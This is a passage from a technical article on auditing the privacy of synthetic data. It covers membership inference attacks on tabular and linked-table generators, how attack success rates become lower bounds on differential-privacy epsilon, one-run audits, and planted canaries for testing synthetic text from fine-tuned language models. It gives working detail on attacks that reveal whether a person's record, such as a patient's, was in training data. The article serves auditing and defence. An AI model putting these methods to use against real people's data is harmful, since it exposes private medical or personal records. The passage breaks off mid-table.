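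Here p<sub>R+x</sub> is the model fitted with x added, and the product runs over the synthetic records s. In practice, the attack uses only the records nearest to x. Suppose there are three, and adding x raises their densities by 10%, 5% and 15%. The score is 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.15, or about 1.33. For a person with no unusual concentration of synthetic records nearby, the score would be closer to 1.

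Both attacks depend on good density estimates, which are hard to make for tables with many columns. In Scassola and colleagues' tests on the Adult dataset, DOMIAS reached an AUC of 0.78 against BayNet but only 0.51 against CTGAN and 0.50 against TabDDPM.

When a density attack fails, another kind of attack may still succeed. In *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a variational autoencoder trained on measurements of 978 genes from cancer patients. Their full dataset covered 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer. The density attack DOMIAS scored 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. An attack that compared each patient's distance to the nearest synthetic record with the distance to the nearest auxiliary record scored 0.83. At a false positive rate of 1%, it identified 38% of the members, while DOMIAS identified about 1%.

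The researchers tuned the distance attack on the challenge data and used shadow generators to calibrate its scores, so an attacker with only the released data might do worse. Their attempt to improve the attack with biological knowledge failed. They tried 86,098 configurations to find the most revealing group of genes, but the attack on the best group scored only 0.70.

### The Synth-MIA benchmark

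The *Synth-MIA* benchmark is the largest comparison of attacks that need no access to the generator. Ward and colleagues trained each of nine generators five times on each of 48 datasets. They ran a range of attacks on every synthetic release and kept the result of the most successful one, reasoning that a real attacker could use any of them.

The average best AUC was low for every generator. It ranged from 0.536 for PATEGAN with ε = 1 to 0.594 for RealTabFormer, with TabDDPM at 0.548 and TabSyn at 0.569. Generators that produced more useful data tended to leak more. Releasing two or three times as many synthetic rows made only a small difference.

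No attack was best on every release. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 25.4% of the releases, more than any other attack. The Data Plagiarism Index, which compares the numbers of synthetic and auxiliary records among a target's nearest neighbours, had the best average rank for AUC. It took about 0.1 seconds per run, against 27 seconds for Gen-LRA. Ward and two of the other benchmark authors had developed both of these attacks, but the case for running several attacks does not depend on which ranked first, because each did best on at least some releases.

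The benchmark also reports that the best attack identified an average of 3% to 5% of training records without any false positives. Part of this success is probably luck. In a dataset of 1,000 rows, only 100 were holdout records, so an attack that ranked records at random would place about 1% of the members above all the holdouts. Choosing the best of ten such attacks afterwards would raise the figure to nearly 3%, if their errors were independent. An auditor can avoid this problem by using one set of records to choose the attack and another to measure its success.

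On the ten benchmark datasets where attacks on PATEGAN did best, the attacks identified 19% of members with no false positives, even with ε = 1. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that a differentially private generator can fail. But if the privacy guarantee holds, an attack whose false positive rate is truly zero can identify almost no members. Either the implementation was faulty, as Stadler and colleagues found with an earlier version of PATEGAN, or much of the result comes from using small holdout sets and selecting the ten worst datasets.

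### Attacks on generators built on marginals

An attacker who knows which generator produced the data can mount a stronger attack with much less computation. MST, for example, preserves selected two-way marginals, so the attacker only needs to examine those. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in an attack called MAMA-MIA, which won a competition for attacks on synthetic data.

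The attacker runs the generator about 50 times on auxiliary data, stops each run once it has selected its marginals, and counts how often it selects each one. The target's score is then

$$\zeta(t)=\sum_{F} w_F\,\frac{P_S(t_F)}{P_R(t_F)},$$

where w<sub>F</sub> is the number of runs that selected marginal F. P<sub>S</sub>(t<sub>F</sub>) and P<sub>R</sub>(t<sub>F</sub>) are the shares of synthetic and auxiliary records that match the target on the columns in F.

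Suppose the generator selected the marginal for age and treatment in 48 of the 50 runs, and the marginal for district and diagnosis in 10. A patient's combination of age and treatment appears in 0.6% of synthetic records but only 0.4% of auxiliary ones, a ratio of 1.5. The shares are equal for the patient's district and diagnosis, so that ratio is 1. The patient's score is 48 × 1.5 + 10 × 1 = 82. A patient with a ratio of 1 for both marginals would score 58.

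Golob and colleagues compared this with the counting-query attack from *TAPAS*, which they gave 4,000 shadow datasets. They used training sets of 1,000 demographic records and ε = 10. Private-GSD is a generator that repeatedly mutates random tables until they match noisy marginals of the real data.

| Generator | AUC, counting queries | AUC, MAMA-MIA | Time, counting queries | Time, MAMA-MIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
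| MST | 0.599 | 0.614 | 1.78 days | 14 minutes |
| PrivBayes | 0.565 | 0.578 | 6.4 hours | 11 seconds |
| Private-GSD | 0.498 | 0.612 | 8.9 days | 6 minutes |

The AUCs are averages over 30 trials and varied by about 0.1 between trials, so the differences for MST and PrivBayes are too small to show that MAMA-MIA is more accurate, though it is clearly faster. DOMIAS performed close to random guessing against all three generators, even at ε = 1000, where the generators offer almost no formal protection.

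All these AUCs are modest partly because the researchers chose their targets at random, so most were ordinary people. However, the auxiliary data in these experiments contained the training records, which helps the attacker. Golob and colleagues also point out that MST's operator can partly defend against the attack by selecting some marginals by hand, because an attacker who simulates the default settings will not discover them.

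### The cost of an audit, and a cheaper alternative

According to Scassola and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues used 75,000 records in total to run a shadow-model audit on training sets of 1,000 records. A hospital with 75,000 patients could run the same audit only on generators trained on a small fraction of its records. Because small training sets tend to leak more, the result might overstate the risk of releasing synthetic data from a generator trained on all the records.

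Auditors can save some work by reusing shadow models. Golob and colleagues put each target into a different random half of the shadow datasets, so one collection served for every target. But the generator still has to run hundreds of times. For Private-GSD with 10,000 training records, producing 500 shadow datasets took 387 days of processor time.

Scassola and colleagues propose ReMIA (Relative Membership Inference Attack) as a cheaper test. Instead of asking whether a record was in the training data, it asks which of two training sets a record came from. Suppose the hospital has 2,000 records:

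1. The auditor splits them at random into two sets of 1,000.
2. The auditor trains the generator separately on each set and obtains two synthetic datasets.
3. A classifier learns to tell the two synthetic datasets apart. The auditor deliberately lets it overfit, stopping when its AUC on the synthetic records reaches 0.99.
4. The classifier then sorts the 2,000 real records into the two original sets. Its AUC on this task is the ReMIA score.

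If the generator has learned only patterns that both sets share, the synthetic datasets differ only by chance, and those differences do not help the classifier sort real patients by training set. If the generator has retained details of individual records, the classifier will pick up some of them. The two training sets can overlap. With 1,500 records, for example, the auditor can put 500 in both sets and 500 in each set alone, then test the classifier on the 1,000 unshared records.

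The next table compares the resources each attack needs. It gives extra records as a multiple of the training set size, and the last column excludes the generator's running time.

| Method | Generator runs | Extra real records | Other computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance check | 1 | 1 | under 0.2 seconds |
| DOMIAS | 1 | 6 | 3 to 4 seconds |
| ReMIA | 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 8 to 23 seconds |
| Shadow models | 1,200 | 20 to 74 | 16 seconds to 68 minutes |

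Scassola and colleagues tested 11 generators on three datasets. They describe ReMIA's sensitivity as comparable to that of the best membership attacks, but this depends on which record is targeted. ReMIA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those of DOMIAS and 0.64 with those of the shadow-model attack on the median record. The correlation with the attack on the most isolated record was only 0.17, statistically indistinguishable from zero. That attack was the strongest in the study and scored 16 percentage points higher than ReMIA on average.

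ReMIA scored above 0.5 in every repetition for 24 of the 33 dataset-generator pairs, compared with 22 for DOMIAS. When the researchers built releases with a known share of copied training records, ReMIA's score rose almost exactly as fast as the best possible attack's. It therefore seems to be a good measure of how much a generator leaks about people in general, but not about the most exposed person.

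One of the clearest examples of the difference is the commercial generator made by Aindo, the researchers' employer. On the California dataset, it had a ReMIA score of 0.52, close to guessing. The shadow-model attack on the most isolated record scored 0.88, revealing a leak that ReMIA alone would have missed, although the researchers could run that attack only once.

ReMIA also tests the generator rather than the released dataset, because the auditor has to train two new copies of it. It suits a hospital choosing between generators or settings. Before publication, the hospital could still run DOMIAS and similar attacks on the finished dataset in a few minutes.

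### Linked tables

Hospital records usually span several tables. A patient may have one row in a table of patients, eight in a table of admissions and fifty in a table of prescriptions. The attacks above examine one row at a time, so they can miss a patient whose rows are individually ordinary but unusual in combination.

In the MIDST challenge, held at a machine-learning security conference in 2025, competitors attacked ClavaDDPM, a diffusion model for linked tables. Some had access to the model's internals and others did not. *Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) reports that the strongest attacks, including the winner's, used only the main table, and that attempts to use the links between tables often did worse. This may mean that linked tables add little risk, or that nobody had yet found a good way to exploit them.

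Ward and colleagues start with an artificial case in which every customer in the training data has 100 transactions and every other customer has one, while the contents of the rows follow the same distribution in both groups. Attacks on the customer table do no better than chance, but an attack that uses the links between customers and transactions reaches an AUC of 0.999.

The attack treats each person's linked rows as a small network. Using only the synthetic data, it trains a graph neural network, a model designed for connected data, to compress each person's network into a list of numbers. The model learns to rebuild the person's main row and a summary of the linked rows from that list. To run a distance check on all of a real person's rows at once, the attacker compresses them in the same way and measures the distance from the resulting list to that of the nearest synthetic person.

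The researchers trained three generators on 1,000 people from each of three datasets and tested the attack on these people and 1,000 others. The table gives the share of members identified at a false positive rate of 1%, with the AUC in brackets. The single-table figures come from the best of three attacks on the main table, chosen separately for each measure.

| Generator | Dataset | Single-table attack | Linked-table attack |
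|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | California census | 11% (0.79) | 15% (0.69) |
| ClavaDDPM | Airbnb | 6% (0.79) | 9% (0.80) |
| ClavaDDPM | Airline customers | 12% (0.69) | 31% (0.66) |
| RelDiff | California census | 13% (0.67) | 22% (0.64) |
| RelDiff | Airbnb | 2% (0.57) | 6% (0.62) |
| RelDiff | Airline customers | 1% (0.51) | 1% (0.49) |
| RealTabFormer | California census | 2% (0.57) | 2% (0.52) |
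| RealTabFormer | Airbnb | 2% (0.58) | 2% (0.58) |
| RealTabFormer | Airline customers | 5% (0.54) | 3% (0.51) |

The new attack often has a lower AUC than the older single-table attacks, but it does better on the confident identifications that matter most to an attacker. On RelDiff's synthetic version of the California census, it identified 15% of the members with no false positives, while the single-table attacks identified none under the same condition. The gain nearly disappears for RealTabFormer, which reproduced the links between tables poorly and so had less information about them to leak.

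Auditing each table separately can also give false reassurance about records in the tables linked to the main one. In ClavaDDPM's Airbnb and airline data, an ordinary distance attack on those linked tables scored 0.51, while the attack that targeted each person's records as a whole scored 0.79 on Airbnb and 0.66 on the airline data. Anyone who establishes that a customer was in the training data also knows that all of that customer's linked rows were there.

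These figures are probably underestimates, because the attacker had no auxiliary data and no shadow models. Training RelDiff once took 48 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a thousand shadow-model runs would take about five and a half years on the same processor.

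## Turning attack success into a bound on privacy loss

A membership inference attack can show that a generator leaks, but an auditor cannot directly compare the attack's AUC with the ε that a differentially private generator guarantees. The auditor can instead use the attack's true and false positive rates to calculate an empirical lower bound on ε, the smallest value consistent with the attack's results. If the hospital's software guarantees ε = 1 and the lower bound is 3, the guarantee is almost certainly false.

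### The limit on every attack

Let D be the hospital's dataset with Mary's record and D′ the same dataset without it. An attacker sees a synthetic release and answers either "member" or "non-member". Let S be the set of all releases to which the attacker would answer "member". If Mary's record is in the data, the generator M produces a release in S with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the attack's true positive rate (TPR). Without her record, the probability is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false positive rate (FPR). The definition of differential privacy then becomes

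$$\text{TPR}\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta .$$

Since the definition covers every possible set S, this limit applies to every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}} .$$

Suppose an attack outputs "member" in 30% of runs with Mary's record and in 1% of runs without it. If δ is negligible, ε must be at least ln(0.30/0.01) = ln 30, or about 3.4. A generator with ε = 1 would limit the true positive rate to about 2.7% at a false positive rate of 1%.

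Strict thresholds often give higher bounds. A true positive rate of 50% with a false positive rate of 10% gives a bound of 1.6, while a true positive rate of 5% with a false positive rate of 0.1% gives 3.9.

An attack can also be good at ruling people out. Swapping D and D′ in the definition gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{1-\text{FPR}-\delta}{1-\text{TPR}} .$$

For an attack with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 70%, the earlier formula gives only 0.35. But the attack outputs "non-member" in 30% of runs without Mary's record and in only 1% of runs with it, so this formula gives 3.4. Auditors calculate both values and keep the larger.

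The rates in these formulas describe repeated runs of the generator on the same two datasets, so a classic audit has to run the generator again for every observation. The scores of many patients in a single release cannot replace these runs, because they all depend on the same run and so are not independent.

### How many runs an audit needs

With few runs, luck can inflate the bound. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that by chance identifies one member and produces no false positives. Its measured false positive rate is zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. Two more runs could bring the bound down to zero.

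Auditors therefore use the lowest plausible true positive rate and the highest plausible false positive rate. They usually take both from Clopper-Pearson confidence intervals, which are based on the binomial distribution. The table shows the resulting bounds at 95% confidence for an attack with a measured true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%, or as close to these as whole-number counts allow. It assumes that δ is negligible.

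| Runs with the record | Runs without it | True positives | False positives | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 10 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 3.2 |

The number of runs also limits how high the bound can go. If an attack makes no mistakes in 1,000 runs of each kind, a false positive rate of 0.37% is still plausible, so the audit proves only that ε is at least 5.6. An audit of this size could not show that a generator violates a claimed ε of 6, even if the generator published every record.

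Tramèr and colleagues used this method on Backpropagation Clipping, a training algorithm with a claimed guarantee of ε = 0.21 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained 100,000 networks on a standard dataset and another 100,000 on the same dataset plus one mislabelled image. The attack had 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. The raw rates give ε = 3.3, and the lower bound was 2.79 at 99.99999999% confidence.

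The cause was a programming error that made the noise thousands of times too small. The team estimated that 1,000 networks, fewer than it used, would have been enough to reject the promised value with 99% confidence, and that this would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor.

They chose the image and the attack's threshold in preliminary experiments, then trained new networks for the measurement so that a lucky choice could not inflate the result.

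### Audits of differentially private generators

Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, audited six programs meant to generate differentially private synthetic tables: two versions each of PrivBayes, MST and DPWGAN (a generative adversarial network trained with added noise). One version of MST and one of DPWGAN had been entered in a 2018 competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, where experts checked the entries for privacy errors.

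Each experiment used 10,000 trained generators: 6,000 as shadow models if the attack needed them, 2,000 to choose the threshold, and the last 2,000 to measure the attack's success.

They compared three levels of access. A black-box attacker sees the synthetic data and knows which algorithm produced them. A white-box attacker also sees the trained parameters. An active white-box attacker can also interfere with training, replacing the target record's effect on each update with an easily recognised artificial signal. All three know both candidate datasets and only have to work out which one the generator used.

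The first experiments used ordinary datasets of 1,000 records and black-box access. An attack based on counting queries found violations of the promised ε in 16 of 24 experiments. All 16 violations involved the four programs from outside the competition, which read the list of categories directly from the real data, a fault that Stadler and colleagues had already reported in PrivBayes. An attack based on distance to the closest record found only 7 of the 16 violations. In the other 9, its AUC was close to 0.5, while the counting-query attack's was at least 0.95.

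To test the noise itself, the researchers then built pairs of datasets that shared the same categories and were as revealing as possible, usually with only two records besides the target. The table shows the lower bounds for a promised ε of 4.

| Generator | Version | Black-box bound | Bound with more access | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivBayes | DataSynthesizer | 4.35 | 4.62 | white-box |
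| PrivBayes | Hazy | 2.64 | 3.35 | white-box |
| MST | Competition | 0 | 2.06 | white-box |
| MST | Smartnoise | 0 | 3.22 | white-box |
| DPWGAN | Competition | 0 | 2.88 | active white-box |

These figures come from the individual experiments. The paper's summary gives slightly different ones for Hazy, Smartnoise and DPWGAN (3.23, 3.10 and 3.02).

The zeros for MST and DPWGAN have two possible explanations. The privacy guarantee covers the trained parameters, and a release is only a sample drawn from them, so the released data may reveal much less than the parameters do. Alternatively, the black-box attacks may be too weak to detect the leakage that exists. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a hospital that publishes only the data should not treat the zero as its real ε.

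DPWGAN's bounds for promised ε values of 1, 2 and 10 were 0.56, 1.29 and 8.31. The last is above the 5.6 limit calculated earlier because DPWGAN, like MST, adds Gaussian noise. The error rates for Gaussian noise follow a known curve, so auditors can infer a large ε without observing extremely rare errors. PrivBayes uses a different kind of noise, and Annamalai and colleagues estimate that auditing it at ε = 10 would take millions of runs.

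The experiments also revealed several other faults:

- Repeated random numbers: the Synthcity version of DPWGAN reused the same random seed, so its noise was identical in every run and hid nothing.
- Training length: the competition version of DPWGAN used the exact number of records to decide when to stop training, so adding one person could change the number of training steps. With a promised ε of 0.1 and one record per training batch, the black-box bound was 35.8. The competition's reviewers had missed this fault.
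- Too little noise: in an older version of DataSynthesizer, the true ε was about twice the promised value. The white-box audit gave bounds of 2.03 for a promised 1 and 3.92 for a promised 2. It missed the fault at a promised 10, which was beyond the range of the audit.
- Preparation of the data: the newer DataSynthesizer had a bound of 4.62 for a promised 4, most likely because it processes the real data in ways that its privacy calculation leaves out.

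More access to the model did not always help. The white-box attacks on DPWGAN missed the large violation caused by the training length because they examined the network that judges records, but the fault mainly affected the network that generates them.

The researchers reported the faults to the developers in February 2024. By May, Hazy, where Ganev worked, had added a warning to its software. Synthcity's latest version still had both of its faults.

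Training 10,000 generators took between 35 minutes and about 14 hours on a 32-core server, which is feasible for a hospital that uses MST or PrivBayes on a small table. This kind of audit would be impractical with a slow generator such as RelDiff.

### Auditing with a single run

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to get many observations from one run. Their audit has five steps:

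1. The auditor chooses a set of test records, which may be ordinary or artificial.
2. The auditor tosses a coin for each one and adds it to the training data only on heads. The rest of the training data stays the same.
3. The algorithm runs once.
4. The auditor scores every test record, guesses "in" for the highest scores and "out" for the lowest, and abstains on the rest.
5. The auditor counts the correct guesses and calculates the smallest ε that could plausibly allow so many.

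The last step relies on a limit for each guess. Before the run, the odds that a test record is in the data are even. If δ = 0, seeing the output can change these odds by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>, so the best possible guess is correct with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}.$$

The limit on the chance of a correct guess, p, is 73% for ε = 1 and 98.2% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that this limit still holds for each guess when the auditor knows how the earlier coins landed. The chance of getting at least v of r guesses right is therefore no greater than the chance of at least v heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This binomial limit needs a small correction when δ is above zero.

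Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. An accuracy of 90% corresponds to an ε of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. After allowing for luck at 95% confidence, the lower bound on ε is about 1.6.

Abstaining helps because most records have little detectable effect on the synthetic data. Making fewer guesses raises accuracy but also makes it easier to score well by chance, so the auditor has to balance the two.

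Steinke and colleagues illustrate the method's limits by calculating the bound for an idealised case where the true ε is known. For each of 100,000 test records, the algorithm publishes +1 if the record is in the data or −1 if it is not, with Gaussian noise added. The best bound comes from guessing on only 1,510 records and getting 1,439 right. This gives ε ≥ 2.675 at δ = 0.00001, but the true ε is 4.38.

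Chance accounts for only a small part of this gap, since 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510 would correspond to an ε of about 3.0 even with no allowance for luck. The correction for δ also lowers the bound. It has to cover algorithms that usually leak little but occasionally expose many records at once, which multiplies the tiny δ by hundreds or thousands. Gaussian noise does not cause such failures, but the general method cannot rule them out.

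The team also audited an image classifier trained on 50,000 pictures, using 5,000 artificial test signals and full access to the training process. The lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for promised values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, respectively. The audit reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76%. The researchers varied the number of guesses and reported the best result. They acknowledge that this makes the true confidence somewhat lower than the stated 95%.

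The bounds were looser when the audit used only the final model, and they fell further as ordinary training data were added. This is a problem for a hospital, whose test records would be a small minority among its real patient records.

### One-run audits of synthetic data

A synthetic release is usually the output of one run, so the same reasoning is useful for auditing data. Amin and colleagues draw on it to test synthetic text by comparing training records with holdout records.

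In *One-Run Privacy Auditing for Structured Generative and Foundation Models*, Chourasia, Zhao and Javaid (2025) audit tabular data using distances instead of membership guesses. They point out that even a million correct guesses out of a million would prove only ε ≥ 12.71, because each guess concerns a single yes-or-no fact. A synthetic record very close to a training record reveals much more than one such guess.

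Their auditor trains the generator on random points and measures how close the synthetic points come to them. Suppose a generator produces ten points in a unit square. Circles of radius 0.01 around these points cover about 0.3% of the square, so if the generator had learned nothing about a random training point, the point would fall inside a circle with that probability. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the probability can be at most 2.72 times as high, or about 0.85%. If well over 0.85% of training points lie this close to synthetic ones, ε must be larger than 1.

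The researchers trained six generators on 100 random points in 60 dimensions and drew 1,000 synthetic points from each. None of the generators guarantees a particular ε.

| Generator | Type | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| CTGAN | adversarial network | 0 |
| CTAB-GAN+ | adversarial network | 0.04 |
| ARF | tree-based model | 2.26 |
| TabDiff | diffusion model | 2.36 |
| TVAE | variational autoencoder | 4.42 |
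| Tabula | language model | 57.53 |

Tabula had clearly memorised its training points. But the experiment encouraged memorisation by training it for a long time on very few points, so the figure does not measure how much Tabula would leak about patients in a large hospital dataset. All three researchers also had ties to Betterdata.ai, which sells synthetic data.

CTGAN's zero is more misleading, because the shadow-model attack by Stadler and colleagues almost always detected one unusual Texas patient in CTGAN's training data. Like the distance checks, the audit that gave this zero misses leaks that leave no synthetic row close to the patient's record.

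### Why a low bound is no guarantee

An audit can prove that ε is at least some value, but only a mathematical proof can set an upper limit, and that limit applies only if the software correctly implements the algorithm in the proof. A small value from an audit may mean that the generator protects people well, but it may also mean that the attack was weak, the auditor chose the wrong record or there were too few runs.

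Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 images before choosing one for the main experiment in their audit. They point out that a failed attack on that image would not have proven the algorithm's privacy guarantee, because differential privacy has to protect every possible record in every possible dataset.

One-run audits have further limits that better attacks cannot remove. In *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2026) calculated the accuracy of the best possible guesser, assuming δ = 0. They describe three algorithms with infinite ε, so an ideal audit of them would be close to 100% accurate. In a one-run audit of these algorithms, however, even the best guesser does little or no better than chance.

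One algorithm, Name and Shame, picks a random record from its input and publishes it. This completely exposes one person but reveals nothing about anyone else. An auditor with 1,000 test records learns that one of them was in the input and has to guess at random about the other 999. Abstaining on those 999 does not help, because one correct guess is too little evidence for a meaningful bound. A hospital's synthetic data generator would behave this way if it copied one patient's record and protected the others.

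All or Nothing publishes its entire input with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. The best guesser's expected accuracy is ½ + p/2, or 50.5% if p is 1%. At that value of p, the auditor would see an empty output in 99 out of 100 audits and have no reason to suspect a problem.

The last example takes a list of zeros and ones and outputs their XOR, which is 1 if the list contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows every entry except Mary's can work hers out with certainty, and differential privacy has to protect against such a person. But a one-run auditor sets every entry by coin toss and does not know the results of the other tosses, so the output gives the auditor no information about any particular entry. Keinan and colleagues call this interference.

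Repeated classic audits can in principle close all three gaps, because with the right pair of datasets, the right attack and enough runs, the lower bound approaches the true ε for any algorithm. For XOR, the auditor changes only Mary's entry, which changes the output every time. With a thousand runs for each value, the auditor would prove that ε is at least 5.6, and more runs would raise the bound.

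Name and Shame needs many more runs. With 1,000 records, it publishes Mary's about once in every thousand runs. In 10,000 runs with her record and 10,000 without it, the auditor would expect to see it about ten times, which gives a bound of only about 0.3. With 100,000 runs of each kind, the bound would be about 3.1. The auditor also has to keep running All or Nothing until its rare output appears often enough. With a real generator, the auditor does not know in advance which patient or dataset to test.

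### When one run is enough

Interference matters for generators built on marginals because every count in a marginal combines many patients' records. Keinan and colleagues show that when an algorithm publishes only one count, the best one-run guesser's accuracy approaches 50% as the number of test records grows.

In *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025) treat each coin toss as a message that the auditor tries to read through the algorithm's noise. They conclude that a one-run audit needs at least as many independent sources of noise as test records, and enough test records to rule out luck. For example, if an algorithm adds separate noise to 1,000 counts, the auditor can give each of 1,000 test records its own count. If it publishes only ten noisy counts, the audit can use at most ten test records, which is too few for a useful bound, so the auditor has to run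 the algorithm repeatedly.

A single run can give a bound close to the true ε when the test records do not interfere with one another. Xiang and colleagues obtained such bounds on simple algorithms that add Gaussian noise to separate numbers, while the method of Steinke and colleagues gave bounds further below the true value. They improved on that method by using the full relationship between false positives and false negatives for Gaussian noise, instead of a single pair of values for ε and δ. On an image classifier, however, their bounds were below the promised values of ε, even with 10,000 test records.

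Xiang and colleagues advise auditors to avoid interference between test records, but Keinan and colleagues found that a little can help. In a simulation of private training with a promised ε of 2, the average bound was 0.49 when each test record had its own coordinate and 0.62 when eight records shared each coordinate. The advice differs because Xiang and colleagues assume a guess for every record, while Keinan and colleagues let the auditor abstain. When the auditor can abstain, adding test records creates more opportunities for confident guesses, until there are so many that they obscure each other's signals.

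Keinan and colleagues also propose telling the guesser the correct answer after each guess, so that it can subtract the effect of records it already knows about. In a simplified, single-step version of private training, the bound from this method kept improving as they added records, while the ordinary one-run bound began to fall beyond five records per coordinate. They have not yet tested the method on realistic training.

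## Planted test records in synthetic text

In a one-run audit, the auditor tosses a coin for each test record to decide whether to add it to the training data. For free text such as doctors' notes, the auditor usually invents these records, which are called canaries. A canary might be a note about a made-up patient who repairs antique clocks. Because the note is fictional, the auditor can read, copy and publish it without exposing anyone.

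### The procedure

A canary audit of the hospital's notes has five steps:

1. The auditor writes a set of canaries, say 1,000, all by the same method.
2. The auditor plants a random half of them among the real notes, often several copies of each, and keeps the other half out.
3. The hospital fine-tunes a language model on the mixture.
4. The model generates synthetic notes from ordinary prompts.
5. The auditor gives every canary a score for how strongly the synthetic notes point to it, and compares the planted canaries with the unplanted ones.

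The auditor compares the planted canaries with the unplanted ones, which serve as the control group, and can report the difference as an AUC or convert it into a lower bound on ε.

The number of copies of each canary to plant depends on whom the audit is meant to protect. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend at least as many copies as the largest number of records one person may contribute. If a hospital uses up to eight notes per patient, the auditor plants each canary eight times to represent a secret that appears in all eight of one patient's notes.

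### Scoring a canary from the text alone

An auditor who has the fine-tuned model can calculate the probability it assigns to each canary, but one who has only the synthetic text needs a substitute for that probability. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested two kinds of substitute.

The similarity score is the average of the 25 highest similarities between the canary and all the synthetic texts. One version measures similarity by how many words two texts share. Another converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists.

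The two-word score, or bigram score, asks how well the synthetic text predicts the canary, one word at a time. For each word w<sub>j</sub> in the canary, the auditor estimates the probability that it follows the word before it:

$$P(w_j\mid w_{j-1})=\frac{C(w_{j-1},w_j)+1}{C(w_{j-1})+V}.$$

Here C is the number of times a word or pair of words occurs in the synthetic text, and V is the number of different words in that text. The score is the product of these probabilities, so adding 1 prevents a single unseen pair from making the score zero.

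Suppose a canary contains the words "patient repairs clocks". The synthetic notes use 1,000 different words, and "patient" occurs 1,000 times. If the canary was in the training data, "patient repairs" appears three times and "repairs clocks" once, but neither pair appears if it was not.

| Canary | "repairs" after "patient" | "clocks" after "repairs" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not planted | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.0000005 |
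| Planted | 4/2,000 | 2/1,003 | 0.000004 |

Planting the canary makes the score eight times higher, even if no single note contains all three words in a row.

A canary made of common words will score well on any release. To correct for this, Meeus and colleagues trained four reference models on the same data, but planted each canary in the training data of only two. They divided the canary's score on the audited release by its average score on the four reference releases. In the example, that average is 0.00000225, so the final score is about 1.8 if the canary was planted and 0.2 if it was not.

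### Detection rates in *The Canary's Echo*

The team fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, on three public datasets: 43,296 excerpts from film reviews (SST-2), 120,000 news articles (AG News) and 100,000 pairs of sentences for testing logical inference (SNLI). They generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones. Each audit used 1,000 canaries, and each planted canary appeared 12 times. Some canaries were real texts that the team had set aside, and others were unusual texts that they generated with a language model. The table gives the AUCs.

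| Dataset | Canaries | With the model | Two-word score | Shared words | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | real text | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| SST-2 | generated | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| AG News | real text | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| AG News | generated | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |
| SNLI | real text | 0.892 | 0.718 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| SNLI | generated | 0.998 | 0.534 | 0.486 | 0.488 |

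The two-word score beat both similarity scores in every row. Its best result, 0.770 on SNLI, came from a variant that gave the canaries their own category label. The team also generated text for that label. A real release would not include such text, so the figure probably overstates what an outsider could do.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the two-word score identified 4% to 10% of the planted canaries on SST-2 and AG News. With access to the model, the attack identified at least 94% in three of the four cases.

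Very little of this leakage consists of copied passages. In one SST-2 experiment with 50-word canaries, the synthetic reviews contained an average of 29.6 word pairs from each planted canary and 28.0 from each unplanted one. The most clearly exposed canary repeated the phrase "Embed from Getty Images", which appeared in the audited release but in none of the reference releases. But the longest passage the release shared with it was 52 of the canary's 296 characters, so a search for copied reviews would probably have missed it.

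### Why a memorised canary can be missing from the output

In the table, the generated canaries are easier to detect than real text when the auditor has the model, but harder when the auditor has only its output. This is because a language model produces one word at a time, and each word depends on the ones before it. Suppose the model has memorised a canary that begins with four nonsense words. An auditor who has the model can feed it those words and measure how strongly it predicts the rest. But when the hospital asks for an ordinary discharge summary, the model almost never produces those four words, so the rest of the canary almost never appears either.

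Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on canaries of varying perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 250 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 250 equally likely words. As perplexity rose towards 100,000, roughly the level of random words, the attack on the model kept improving, while the attack on its output improved at first and then fell to about chance level.

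Their solution was a canary with a familiar opening and an unusual continuation. The opening comes from a real text, so the fine-tuned model is fairly likely to write something like it. Another language model writes the rest in less predictable words, which the fine-tuned model has to memorise. In the hospital's case, the canary could start like any other discharge summary and then move on to antique clocks.

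The next table shows how the two-word score performed with openings of different lengths. The team kept the overall perplexity of the mixed and fully generated canaries at about 31. The last two columns give the share of planted canaries identified at a 1% false positive rate.

| Words of real text at the start | AUC, SST-2 | AUC, AG News | Identified, SST-2 | Identified, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
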